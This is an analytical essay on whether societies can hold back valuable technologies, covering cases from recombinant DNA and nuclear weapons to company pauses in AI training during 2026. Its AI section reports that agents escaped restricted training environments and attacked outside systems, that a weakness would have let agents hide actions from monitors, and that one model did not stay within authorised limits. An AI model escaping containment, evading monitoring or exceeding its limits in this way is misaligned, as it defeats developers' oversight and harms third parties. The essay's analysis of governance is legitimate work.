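Grace thinks history contains many examples of people holding back technologies that promised money or power, which would count against the claim that nobody can. Her 2022 essay lists valuable technologies that, by her guess, people developed or adopted far more slowly than they could have because of concerns about safety or ethics. The list includes nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning, new recreational drugs and geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate, for example by spreading reflective particles high in the air. It also includes vaccines against strep A bacteria. According to Grace, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A kills about 500,000 people a year.

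Grace also points out that small obstacles can delay a valuable technology that nobody opposes. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial diseases were killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time. The delay suggests that the economic forces behind a technology can be weaker than they look in hindsight. However, it came from neglect rather than restraint, so it does not show that people can hold back from a technology once they see its value.

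AI Impacts, a research group that Grace helped to found, set a stricter test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. A case counts only if someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology and gave it up because it would harm other people. The group has investigated three cases so far. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that geoengineering would be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, and that some countries lost $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year by resisting nuclear power. The third case is challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. The group estimates that the lack of such trials for covid vaccines led to between 100,000 and a million deaths.

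Stigma held back geoengineering research without any legal ban. Climate scientists mostly regarded the subject as disreputable until 2006, when a journal editor broke the taboo. Within two years the number of papers on it had risen more than twentyfold, according to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* Regulators also hold technologies back, because people blame them for approvals that go wrong but rarely thank them for ones that go well.

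Limits on using a technology can also slow its improvement. Manufacturers usually get better at making something as they make more of it, and a common rule of thumb is

C = C₁x^(−b),

where C is the cost of the latest unit, C₁ is the cost of the first, x is the number built so far and b measures how fast the makers learn. If each doubling of x cuts the cost by 20 per cent, an industry that has built 100 reactors pays about 56 per cent more for the next one than an industry that has built 400. American safety rules had already multiplied the cost of building a reactor by ten, by AI Impacts' estimate, and the slower learning made nuclear power less attractive still.

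### What the lists miss and what they wrongly include

Matthijs Maas has compiled a much longer list. His examples in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for Verfassungsblog, include radiological weapons designed to scatter "death dust", American weather control during the Vietnam War, and a ten-gigaton bomb proposed by the physicist Edward Teller. Nobody built the bomb, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Elsewhere Maas mentions about 160 candidate cases, though he says many need much more investigation.

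Maas argues that this list, though long, is probably incomplete. People remember the weapons that armies used and the treaties that failed, but abandoned plans get little attention, if anyone recorded them. People also tend to explain restraint away. When a government gives up a weapon because it is dangerous, later generations may assume it would never have worked.

Lists of restraint can also be misleading because they include technologies that would not have worked or were bad investments, and giving those up takes no special willpower. Maas suggests that electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century partly because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring. A simpler explanation is that the batteries of the time stored too little energy for long journeys. He also includes nuclear-powered aircraft, which governments dropped partly because of the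 cost.

AI Impacts considers a version of this problem the biggest reason to doubt its own cases. Society would have gained enormously from an earlier covid vaccine, but Pfizer and Moderna might not have gained much, since demand for vaccines was not changing quickly. A company has not resisted much temptation if the benefit it gives up would have gone to other people. Frontier AI companies expect to collect a large share of the technology's value themselves, and some already have billions of dollars in revenue.

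A list of successes, however long, cannot show how often restraint works, because it leaves out the failed attempts to hold a technology back. Individual cases are more useful because they show what people gave up, who wanted it, who enforced the limit, how long it held and who broke it.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to splice bacterial genes into a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. In June 1971 his student Janet Mertz described the work at a course on Long Island, and an instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Pollack feared that the virus's genes could get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut as well as in laboratories. Berg put off the experiment. According to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991),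 Pollack later described the situation as a "pre-Hiroshima condition".

By 1973 other researchers had put genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking biologists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment until they understood the dangers. According to *Trust in Science*, one kind put genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins into self-copying pieces of DNA, and the other joined such pieces to DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses. The signatories wanted to do these experiments themselves, and they included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had invented much of the method.

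The moratorium was voluntary. Many scientists protested, but they all observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It lasted seven months, until about 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume the work under strict rules.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned those rules into detailed guidelines in 1976. The riskiest permitted experiments required airlocks and protective clothing, and researchers had to shower before leaving. Some experiments had to use weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory. Congress considered at least a dozen bills to regulate the research but passed none. The NIH could still withhold money from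 anyone who broke its rules. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* relates that the NIH relaxed them in January 1979 because no experiment with *E. coli* had done any harm.

In *Do Research Moratoria Work?* (1997), the physician Robert Cook-Deegan found no violations during the voluntary pause and two under the guidelines that followed. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, were racing to copy the gene for rat insulin. One of them, Axel Ullrich, used a piece of carrier DNA that an NIH committee had approved but the director had not yet certified, apparently because he did not know the difference. He destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified carrier, which was less safe. His superiors announced the result that May without mentioning the violation, and a reporter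 for *Science* revealed it in September.

In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, deliberately broke the rules by putting recombinant DNA into two patients with a blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. He had to resign as head of his department and lost several grants. Cook-Deegan thought this was a fitting punishment for someone who had probably acted to enhance his reputation.

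The moratorium is good evidence that competing scientists can stop quickly and together when they fear the same danger, but weak evidence that they would stop for decades. Cook-Deegan compared it to racing drivers holding their positions for a few laps under a caution flag, and doubted that researchers would have respected a permanent limit once the dangers looked speculative and the rewards grew.

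The NIH also had unusual power because it funded most of the work. It had much less power over research on in vitro fertilisation, which the US government declined to fund for most of the years after 1980. That research moved to private clinics that charged patients, and in 1988 a congressional agency concluded that the government had given up its most direct way to influence the research. AI companies are more like the clinics because they raise their money from investors and customers.

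Berg doubted that his Asilomar model would work again. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004), he explained that scientists had gained the public's trust by raising the alarm themselves, and had settled the matter before a permanent opposition could form. He thought later disputes, such as those over stem cells and genetically modified crops, involved too much money and too many conflicts over values. Many AI researchers have also raised the alarm, but only after their field had become a large industry.

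### Heritable genome editing

If doctors change the DNA of an embryo, the resulting child may pass the change on to later generations. Several governments restricted this before anyone knew how to do it safely. Cook-Deegan reports that by 1997 every country that had explicitly addressed the question had imposed some limit. Germany and Denmark had made it a crime, and British regulators could not license it. In the United States, the NIH's committee on recombinant DNA said only that it would "not at present entertain proposals", which left it free to consider them later.

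These early limits held back little work, because hardly anyone could have done what they forbade. That changed in 2012, when researchers showed that a bacterial defence system called CRISPR could cut DNA cheaply at a chosen point. In 2015 groups of scientists publicly asked their colleagues not to use it to make gene-edited babies, much as Berg's group had called for restraint in 1974. The US Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for such work, and has had to renew that rule each year in a spending bill.

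In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in an attempt to protect them from HIV. Their father had the virus, but doctors had an established way to prevent him from passing it on, so the girls faced the risks of editing for very little medical benefit. A third child was born the following year. Scientists around the world condemned He, and a court in Shenzhen found that he and two colleagues had practised medicine illegally and forged ethics documents. It sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. China then made it a crime to implant an edited human embryo.

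Grace finds the wider restraint remarkable because countries have barely pursued genetic changes to humans, even though such changes might make them more competitive and no explicit agreement forbids them. But most couples who want to avoid passing on a genetic disease can already create several embryos and choose one without it. Editing would help the few who cannot. It might also let parents choose traits such as intelligence, but many genes each affect these traits slightly, and nobody knows how to change enough of them safely. Countries have therefore not yet had to keep the ban when breaking it could make them more competitive.

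Pressure on the limit has increased. In May 2025 three organisations representing gene therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium. By the end of that year several start-ups were working on embryo editing. One of them, Preventive, had raised about $30 million and said it would not attempt a pregnancy unless its research showed the method was safe. Its backers included Sam Altman, according to the *Wall Street Journal*.

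Governments can also loosen a ban by redefining what it covers. In 1997 Cook-Deegan described a proposed treatment for women whose mitochondria, small structures that supply cells with energy, carry a harmful mutation. Doctors would move the nucleus of the woman's egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. Her daughters would pass on the donor's mitochondria, so most bans on heritable changes would have prohibited the treatment, although it was hard to say whom a ban would protect. Britain legalised a version of the treatment in 2015, after the government decided that it did not count as genetic modification. Ten years later doctors in Newcastle reported that eight children had been born through the treatment.

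Cook-Deegan warned that lawmakers can rarely foresee a technology's uses well enough to ban only the harmful ones. Lawmakers would have the same difficulty defining a forbidden AI system in law. Exceptions could help, but if a regulator can grant them easily, companies have a reason to keep asking for them.

### Biological weapons

*Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2024) lists advanced biological weapons, human cloning and eugenics among the technologies that humanity chose not to develop or chose to stop advancing. Eugenics is an odd example, since American states sterilised more than 60,000 people before they gave it up. Biological weapons are a mixed example, since governments publicly renounced them but one of the largest continued to develop them in secret.

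The United States built an arsenal of germs and toxins after 1943. President Richard Nixon renounced it in 1969, partly because his advisers thought it added little to the country's nuclear weapons and might encourage poorer states to build their own. In 1972 governments agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. It came into force in March 1975 and had 188 parties by 2025 (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*).

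The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. If one country suspects another, it can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. The Soviet Union, a permanent member that had helped draft the convention, created Biopreparat soon after signing it. Biopreparat claimed to make medicines, but it and the military laboratories employed tens of thousands of people and worked on weapons made from anthrax, plague and smallpox.

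In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American intelligence suspected the truth but could not prove it. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. By then it had been running in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention for 17 years. Many of its scientists had believed the Americans were cheating as well, and without inspections nobody could show them otherwise.

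Imperiale and Casadevall point out that nobody documented a biological attack by one state on another in the treaty's first fifty years. This is a real achievement, but the weapons' drawbacks may explain it as much as the treaty does. Germs work slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own troops. The main breach, by the Soviet Union, involved developing weapons rather than using them, and for superintelligence, development might be the dangerous part. Cheating may also have continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 2025 the US State Department still judged that Russia and North Korea had offensive programmes, which both countries deny.

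### Nuclear weapons

John F. Kennedy said in 1960 that as many as 20 countries might be able to make nuclear weapons by the end of 1964. In 1963 he said that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Five countries had tested a bomb by the end of 1964, and nine have nuclear weapons today. Kennedy was arguing for arms control both times, so he had reason to stress the danger, but few experts of his day expected the number to stay below ten for another sixty years.

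Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments began or considered, and 68 to 74 per cent of them stopped before producing a bomb. Ten countries did build one, including South Africa, which made six and dismantled them around 1990. Some of the governments counted only considered the idea, so the percentages overstate how many countries gave up a bomb that was within their reach. But Sweden had done years of serious work before it stopped in the 1960s, and Taiwan and South Korea were making progress when the United States pressed them to stop.

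The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament. Nearly all other countries promise not to acquire the weapons and allow inspectors to check their nuclear material. The superpowers enforced the bargain with threats, sanctions and export controls. The United States also promised to protect allies such as West Germany and Japan with its own nuclear weapons. For many countries, an ally's nuclear weapons came close to being a substitute for their own, although Barnett and colleagues see no substitute for the bomb.

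India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, broke its rules, announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a bomb three years later. Iraq and Libya had secret nuclear weapons programmes while they were members, but neither finished a weapon. Making the material for a bomb usually takes large, specialised plants, which are harder to hide than a laboratory that grows anthrax.

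Limits on nuclear weapons have weakened in recent years. The last treaty restricting the American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, and China has been rapidly adding to its own. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances about its borders, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran, which then suspended cooperation with inspectors. Governments may conclude that a country is safer with its own nuclear weapons than with other countries' promises. About seven in ten South Koreans say in polls that they want their country to have nuclear weapons.

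Nuclear weapons are the best evidence that governments can restrain something they badly want. They also suggest that such restraint is usually partial, since nobody stopped the first bomb and the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep theirs. Partial success may not be enough for superintelligence. AI Impacts contrasts AI with nuclear power, where someone worried about waste will think two plants roughly twice as bad as one, so having fewer plants reduces the danger proportionately.

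### Guns in Japan and mirror bacteria

Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using thousands of them. Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, describes in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) how the country then returned to the sword. In his account, the samurai disliked a weapon that let a farmer kill a trained warrior, and the Tokugawa government, which ruled from 1603, licensed gunsmiths and gradually ordered fewer guns from them. Maas lists the case as a 250-year firearms ban.

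Historians have objected that there was no general ban on guns. David Howell, a historian of Japan, has shown that farmers kept many guns, often more than the local warriors had, to protect their crops from animals. The government restricted who could own guns and how they could use them, and armies kept old ones in their stores. Demand fell mainly because the wars ended, and Japan had little reason to improve its guns until Commodore Perry's warships arrived. The case shows that a strong government without nearby enemies can let a weapon stagnate, but it is much weaker evidence that a society can decide to abandon one.

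Mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet, would be built from mirror images of the molecules in known organisms. Many of these molecules can take a left-handed or a right-handed form, but all known organisms build their proteins from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed ones. Chemists can already make some of the reversed molecules, and it might one day be possible to build an entire bacterium from them. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, warned in *Science* that such a bacterium could evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, which recognise germs partly by the shapes of their molecules. It might also have few natural predators.

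A group of scientists asked researchers not to make mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for the work, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. Some of the group had been working towards mirror cells and gave up the goal. They thought success was at least ten years away, so nobody yet has a product or a lead to protect. The group did not propose stopping research on mirror molecules, which could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. At meetings in 2025, scientists debated which work to allow, such as making a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins.

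The request is like Berg's but has no end date. It has been easy to follow so far because few people want a whole mirror bacterium and nobody can make one. AI Impacts suspects that a taboo among scientists works best at this stage and may not work in a field like AI, where many people have already built careers.

### What went with lasting restraint

Maas names some features that seem to have helped hold technologies back in the past. Development was slow, with an uncertain reward and nothing to sell in the meantime, a single institution controlled the technology, or the public disliked it. He considers all of these weaker or absent in AI. He also thinks AI lacks many of the features that allowed countries to ban weapons together, but he still wants lawyers to study how restraint might work in case the world needs it.

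Six cases are too few to show which conditions matter most, particularly since they were chosen because some restraint occurred. No single condition seems necessary. Governments limited the spread of nuclear weapons even though armies wanted them. Revulsion is not enough on its own, since Soviet scientists prepared for germ warfare even though it disgusted most people. Some conditions can also change. CRISPR made embryo editing cheap, and an American promise of protection gave allies a substitute for their own bomb.

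Two of the conditions are in dispute for AI because people disagree about what they would need to give up or detect. Aguirre believes humanity can get nearly all the benefits it wants from AI without building superhuman general systems. Barnett and his colleagues think nothing can replace full automation. AI Impacts doubts that violations would be as visible as a half-built nuclear power plant, since a data centre training an AI may look like one updating a search engine.

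| Condition | Where it went with restraint | Where it was missing | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low military value | Embryo editing, and germ weapons in the view of Nixon's advisers | Nuclear weapons, whose spread governments still limited | Does not hold: armies want AI for intelligence, planning and cyberattacks |
| Visible violations | Nuclear tests and large plants for bomb material | Soviet germ laboratories, which stayed secret for years | Disputed: the largest data centres are easy to find, but what they are doing is not |
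| Few suppliers | NIH money for recombinant DNA, and nuclear materials | Germ weapons, which need mostly ordinary laboratory equipment | Holds for now: few companies can make the most advanced chips |
| Available substitutes | Embryo screening, and an ally's nuclear protection | North Korea, which did not trust an ally's protection | Disputed: Aguirre thinks more limited AI would do, while Barnett and colleagues do not |
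| Shared revulsion | Germ warfare and gene-edited babies | Recombinant DNA, where fear of an accident was enough for a short pause | Does not hold for AI in general, and disputed for superintelligence |
| Little to sell along the way | Mirror bacteria | In vitro fertilisation, which clinics sold to patients | Does not hold: each new model brings in revenue that helps to pay for the next |

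## Attempts to slow AI, 2023 to 2026

In 1974 eleven biologists asked their colleagues to stop two kinds of experiment, and they did. Since 2023 tens of thousands of people have asked AI companies for something similar, with much less effect. In the summer of 2026, some of the companies began to stop parts of their own work. These requests and stoppages test whether outside pressure can slow AI and whether the companies are able to slow down at all.

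### Two requests that stopped nothing

The Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in an open letter published on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories also wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field.

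No leading company announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Google said in May 2023 that it was training a model called Gemini. In December it presented the finished model and claimed that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most of the tests it reported. Musk announced his own AI company in July 2023. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, but he was correcting an early draft of the letter, not agreeing to its request. OpenAI's ordinary gap between models during those six months could have been mistaken for a pause.

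Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a pause "made little sense back then". The models of 2023 could not act on their own coherently or deceive people to a significant degree, so he thought researchers would have had little to study. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. This is a fair point about alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend. But the signatories wanted companies and independent experts to use the time to agree on safety rules that outsiders would audit, and Amodei now wants Congress to require audits. People could have started on those rules in 2023, regardless of what the models could do.

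The institute's October 2025 statement on superintelligence had unusually broad support, including from Prince Harry, the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon, and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks. More than 100,000 people signed within weeks. AI development did not stop this time either, but the statement is a poor test of whether companies can stop, because it set no date or training limit that a company could be caught ignoring. Its demand has since found support in Congress. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, who wrote in November 2026 that Congress should urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and that this "can't wait until 2027."

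### The companies and their staff ask for brakes

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a global agreement to pause or at least slow the development of new frontier models for a time, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software engineer recalls calling Anthropic's offer to slow down if every rival did "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival never would.

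In July, AI company employees asked for less in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", but their request carried more weight because they built the systems in question. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, quotes their admission of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Days earlier, as The AI Daily Brief noted, OpenAI had joined nearly every large technology company in urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI. The two positions are hard to reconcile because nobody can control how fast a model develops once anyone can download and improve it.

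The employees had asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible, not for a slowdown itself, so it is not evidence against them that no training stopped. They did put on record that many people inside the companies thought their employers could not control the speed of AI development alone.

### The stoppages of 2026

In the summer and early autumn of 2026, AI agents at more than one company escaped the restricted environments where their developers trained and tested them, and some attacked outside computer systems. The companies stopped work in response.

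OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. Companies rely on it to turn a model that predicts text into one that can carry out long jobs. OpenAI also paused some uses of its frontier models inside its research clusters. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its largest planned reinforcement learning run "remains on hold" while smaller training and testing continued. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August.

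The next pause came within a month and went further. On 20 September OpenAI stopped both reinforcement learning on its most capable models and internal use of them. During the pause, it cut its research systems off from the internet and had teams of AI agents look for ways out. The agents found several, which OpenAI says it fixed. It restarted training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

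OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October, so for three weeks anyone relying on its public statements would have thought training was still paused. Outsiders also could not confirm all the repairs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

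OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November, gives this as an example of how the company was "pacing the development and release" of its models. By December Mowshowitz was counting GPT-6.2 Astra among the most capable systems, so shelving one model did not keep OpenAI away from the frontier for long. The company's standing rules may slow it more. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from training to internal use and from there to the public. OpenAI says such requirements delay releases but does not say by how much.

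Anthropic announced at the end of August that it had paused training in its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. It also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters, and had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that such pauses were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down.

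These episodes refute the strongest version of the claim that nobody can stop. A leading company can halt its most important training within days, restart it later and still be a leading company. The pauses had drawbacks, since OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". But they resemble an airline grounding its planes to fix a faulty part, when it fully intends to fly again and would be unwise to fly in the meantime. A company that stops because its own systems have become unsafe to run is protecting itself as well as the public, so the pauses are weak evidence of whether it would stop for the public's sake alone.

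### From a plan to a timetable

In January 2026, Amodei called even a substantial slowdown untenable. By September he had changed his mind about slowing, though not about stopping, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* he proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give independent evaluators access similar to its employees' so they could check whether it kept its promises, much as some bank regulators place supervisors inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree, with help from their governments, on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, those governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify what the other was doing.

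Anthropic committed to the embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals the same day.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay and two more models in November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost on a site hostile to regulation. Amodei had said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, and nobody had named a speed, so no release could have broken a promise about pacing.

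In the essay's more specific sequel, published on 30 November, Amodei gave three reasons for rejecting a stop or a pause: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He added that if Anthropic ever came to doubt that it could be built safely, "we would stop". So he thinks his own company could stop, and getting everyone else to stop must be the part he considers infeasible. He also wrote that steering without slowing down was no longer enough at "this most treacherous stretch of the journey".

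He wanted Congress to base a law on five principles, which would apply to companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets them out:

1. Companies assess the risks of a new frontier model before they train it or use it internally, as well as before they release it, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency, or a third party that it has approved, tests and audits the models. The authorities can block training, internal use or release if the risk to society is unacceptable.
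3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with access close to an employee's.
4. A company waits before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could extend it.
5. The authorities can stop the training or use of a model that reaches a given level of ability without safeguards to match.

The second and fifth principles would allow an official to stop a company's training until it met a standard. That is a conditional pause, so when Amodei objects to pausing, he must mean a general pause that applies to careful and careless companies alike.

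Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that a company which obeys the law should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. He is less convinced by Amodei's "race to the top", in which a company leads the field while behaving responsibly and so puts pressure on its rivals to do the same. He argues that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence, and that its own standards are still far too low. Altman's promise to match the embedded evaluators is some evidence for Amodei's mechanism, although a company gives up much less by allowing evaluators in than by slowing down.

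### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic also took steps alone. It had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November but put this off until January. The company wanted to use the delay, of at least six weeks, to align the model better and protect it from theft. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident prompted the delay and that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Anthropic said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January, and it stopped general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse.

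Anthropic calls its 14-day wait before a new model helps to build the next one an experiment, and it exempts safety research.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had already criticised the September essay with a picture of a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei, he wrote, wanted to slow to about 50 when the driver needed to stop. The new offer made him think that 85 would have been a better figure. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that Anthropic is six generations of models away from losing control. If it waits 14 days with each, and nobody makes any progress during the waits, people gain

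6 × 14 = 84 days,

or less than three months before the disaster he expects.

This calculation leaves out the six-week delay and anything Congress might add. Otherwise, it favors Anthropic, as Häggström intended. Researchers would keep working during each wait with the models they already had, so Lifland's group estimated the total delay at about two weeks rather than 84 days.

Häggström's moral complaint does not depend on the number. Amodei thinks 60 to 90 days would be right for everyone but will not wait that long unless his competitors do. Häggström replies that someone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay it.

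Amodei defends a six-week delay as "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would be risking about half of it. But he also wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. To gain even one year, the whole field would need to stop completely for six weeks nearly nine times.

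Tech Trenches adds that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic had already told investors in October, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts that there probably was some delay, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but the dates still come only from Anthropic. Evaluators with real access could check them. Until they do and publish their findings, a rival has little reason to slow down in response.

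### What a pause costs in progress

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scores about 126 on it and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, scores 167. The best score has risen by 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. If every developer stopped all work for *d* days and then carried on at the old rate of *r* points a year, the progress forgone would be

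r × d / 365.

With *r* at 14.5, a six-week stop costs about 1.7 points, which is 4 per cent of the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra.

| Stop | Length | Points forgone if everyone had stopped everything |
|---|---|---|
| The pause people asked for in March 2023 | 6 months | About 4, at the slower rate of that time |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | 14 days | 0.6 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | 11 days | 0.4 |
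| Anthropic's delay in pretraining | 6 weeks | 1.7 |
| The wait Amodei wants in law | 60 to 90 days | 2.4 to 3.6 |

The real losses were probably smaller, because no company stopped everything and most did not stop at all. The index tracks the best model from any company, so a pause by one company while a rival is ahead may not affect it. When Lifland and his colleagues allowed for the work that continues during Anthropic's delay, they estimated a loss of two to three days, or about a tenth of a point.

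The formula also leaves out any catching up after a stop. Researchers still have ideas and chip makers still deliver chips during a stop, so work could resume at a faster rate. A company that lost six weeks would make them up in 60 weeks if it progressed 10 per cent faster than before, or in 12 weeks if it progressed 50 per cent faster.

Recursive self-improvement would instead raise the figure. A six-week stop that delays everything after it is worth 1.7 points at today's rate of progress but 3.3 if the rate doubles, because each later week would contain more progress. Points can't measure how people use the time. A six-week stop would be worth more if Anthropic used it to make its next model much harder to steal than if its staff waited.

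Effects this small would be hard to see in the index. Two editions of Epoch's figures for one model, OpenAI's o1, differ by 0.4 points, as much as the entire estimated effect of the September pause. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra 13 months later, the best score rose at about the usual rate. That period includes the pauses of August 2026 but none of the later ones, and nobody knows whether GPT-6 Astra would have been better, or released earlier, without the August pauses. Companies have shown that they can stop particular work for a few weeks, but there is no sign yet that the field has slowed. The leading companies have not yet tried stopping all at once, so the claim that such a stop would fail is still a prediction.

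### Opposition in America

VOA quotes President Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. His administration uses "superintelligence", or "SI", for what most people call AI, so he was defending the whole industry and not just systems smarter than people. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements and that "we have to be careful."

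The investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Other critics suspect regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep out competitors. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei answered that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of" and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies down.

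Some people at smaller companies are not convinced. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, said that rules suited to companies with large legal teams would let incumbents shut out newcomers. He also complained that Amodei said a lot about aligning AI but didn't address how to align the officials who could switch it off.

His worry about incumbents applies more to some of the five principles than to others. Audits and resident evaluators cost roughly the same for large and small companies, so they would most burden a newcomer that had just reached the frontier. The waiting period would hurt the leader most, because it applies to models much more capable than earlier ones, and a company that was catching up could keep working while the leader waited. The question about officials is harder to answer. A regulator who can block a model for safety reasons can also block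 one to please a friend or punish an enemy, and a law would need courts and clear procedures to prevent that.

Other opponents went to court. On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in California on behalf of all subscribers. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, largely on the day Amodei published his September essay, and that subscribers will get less for their money. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Their lawyer shares the fear behind the slowdown, warning that AI "could kill us all" if profit-making companies controlled safety through private agreements.

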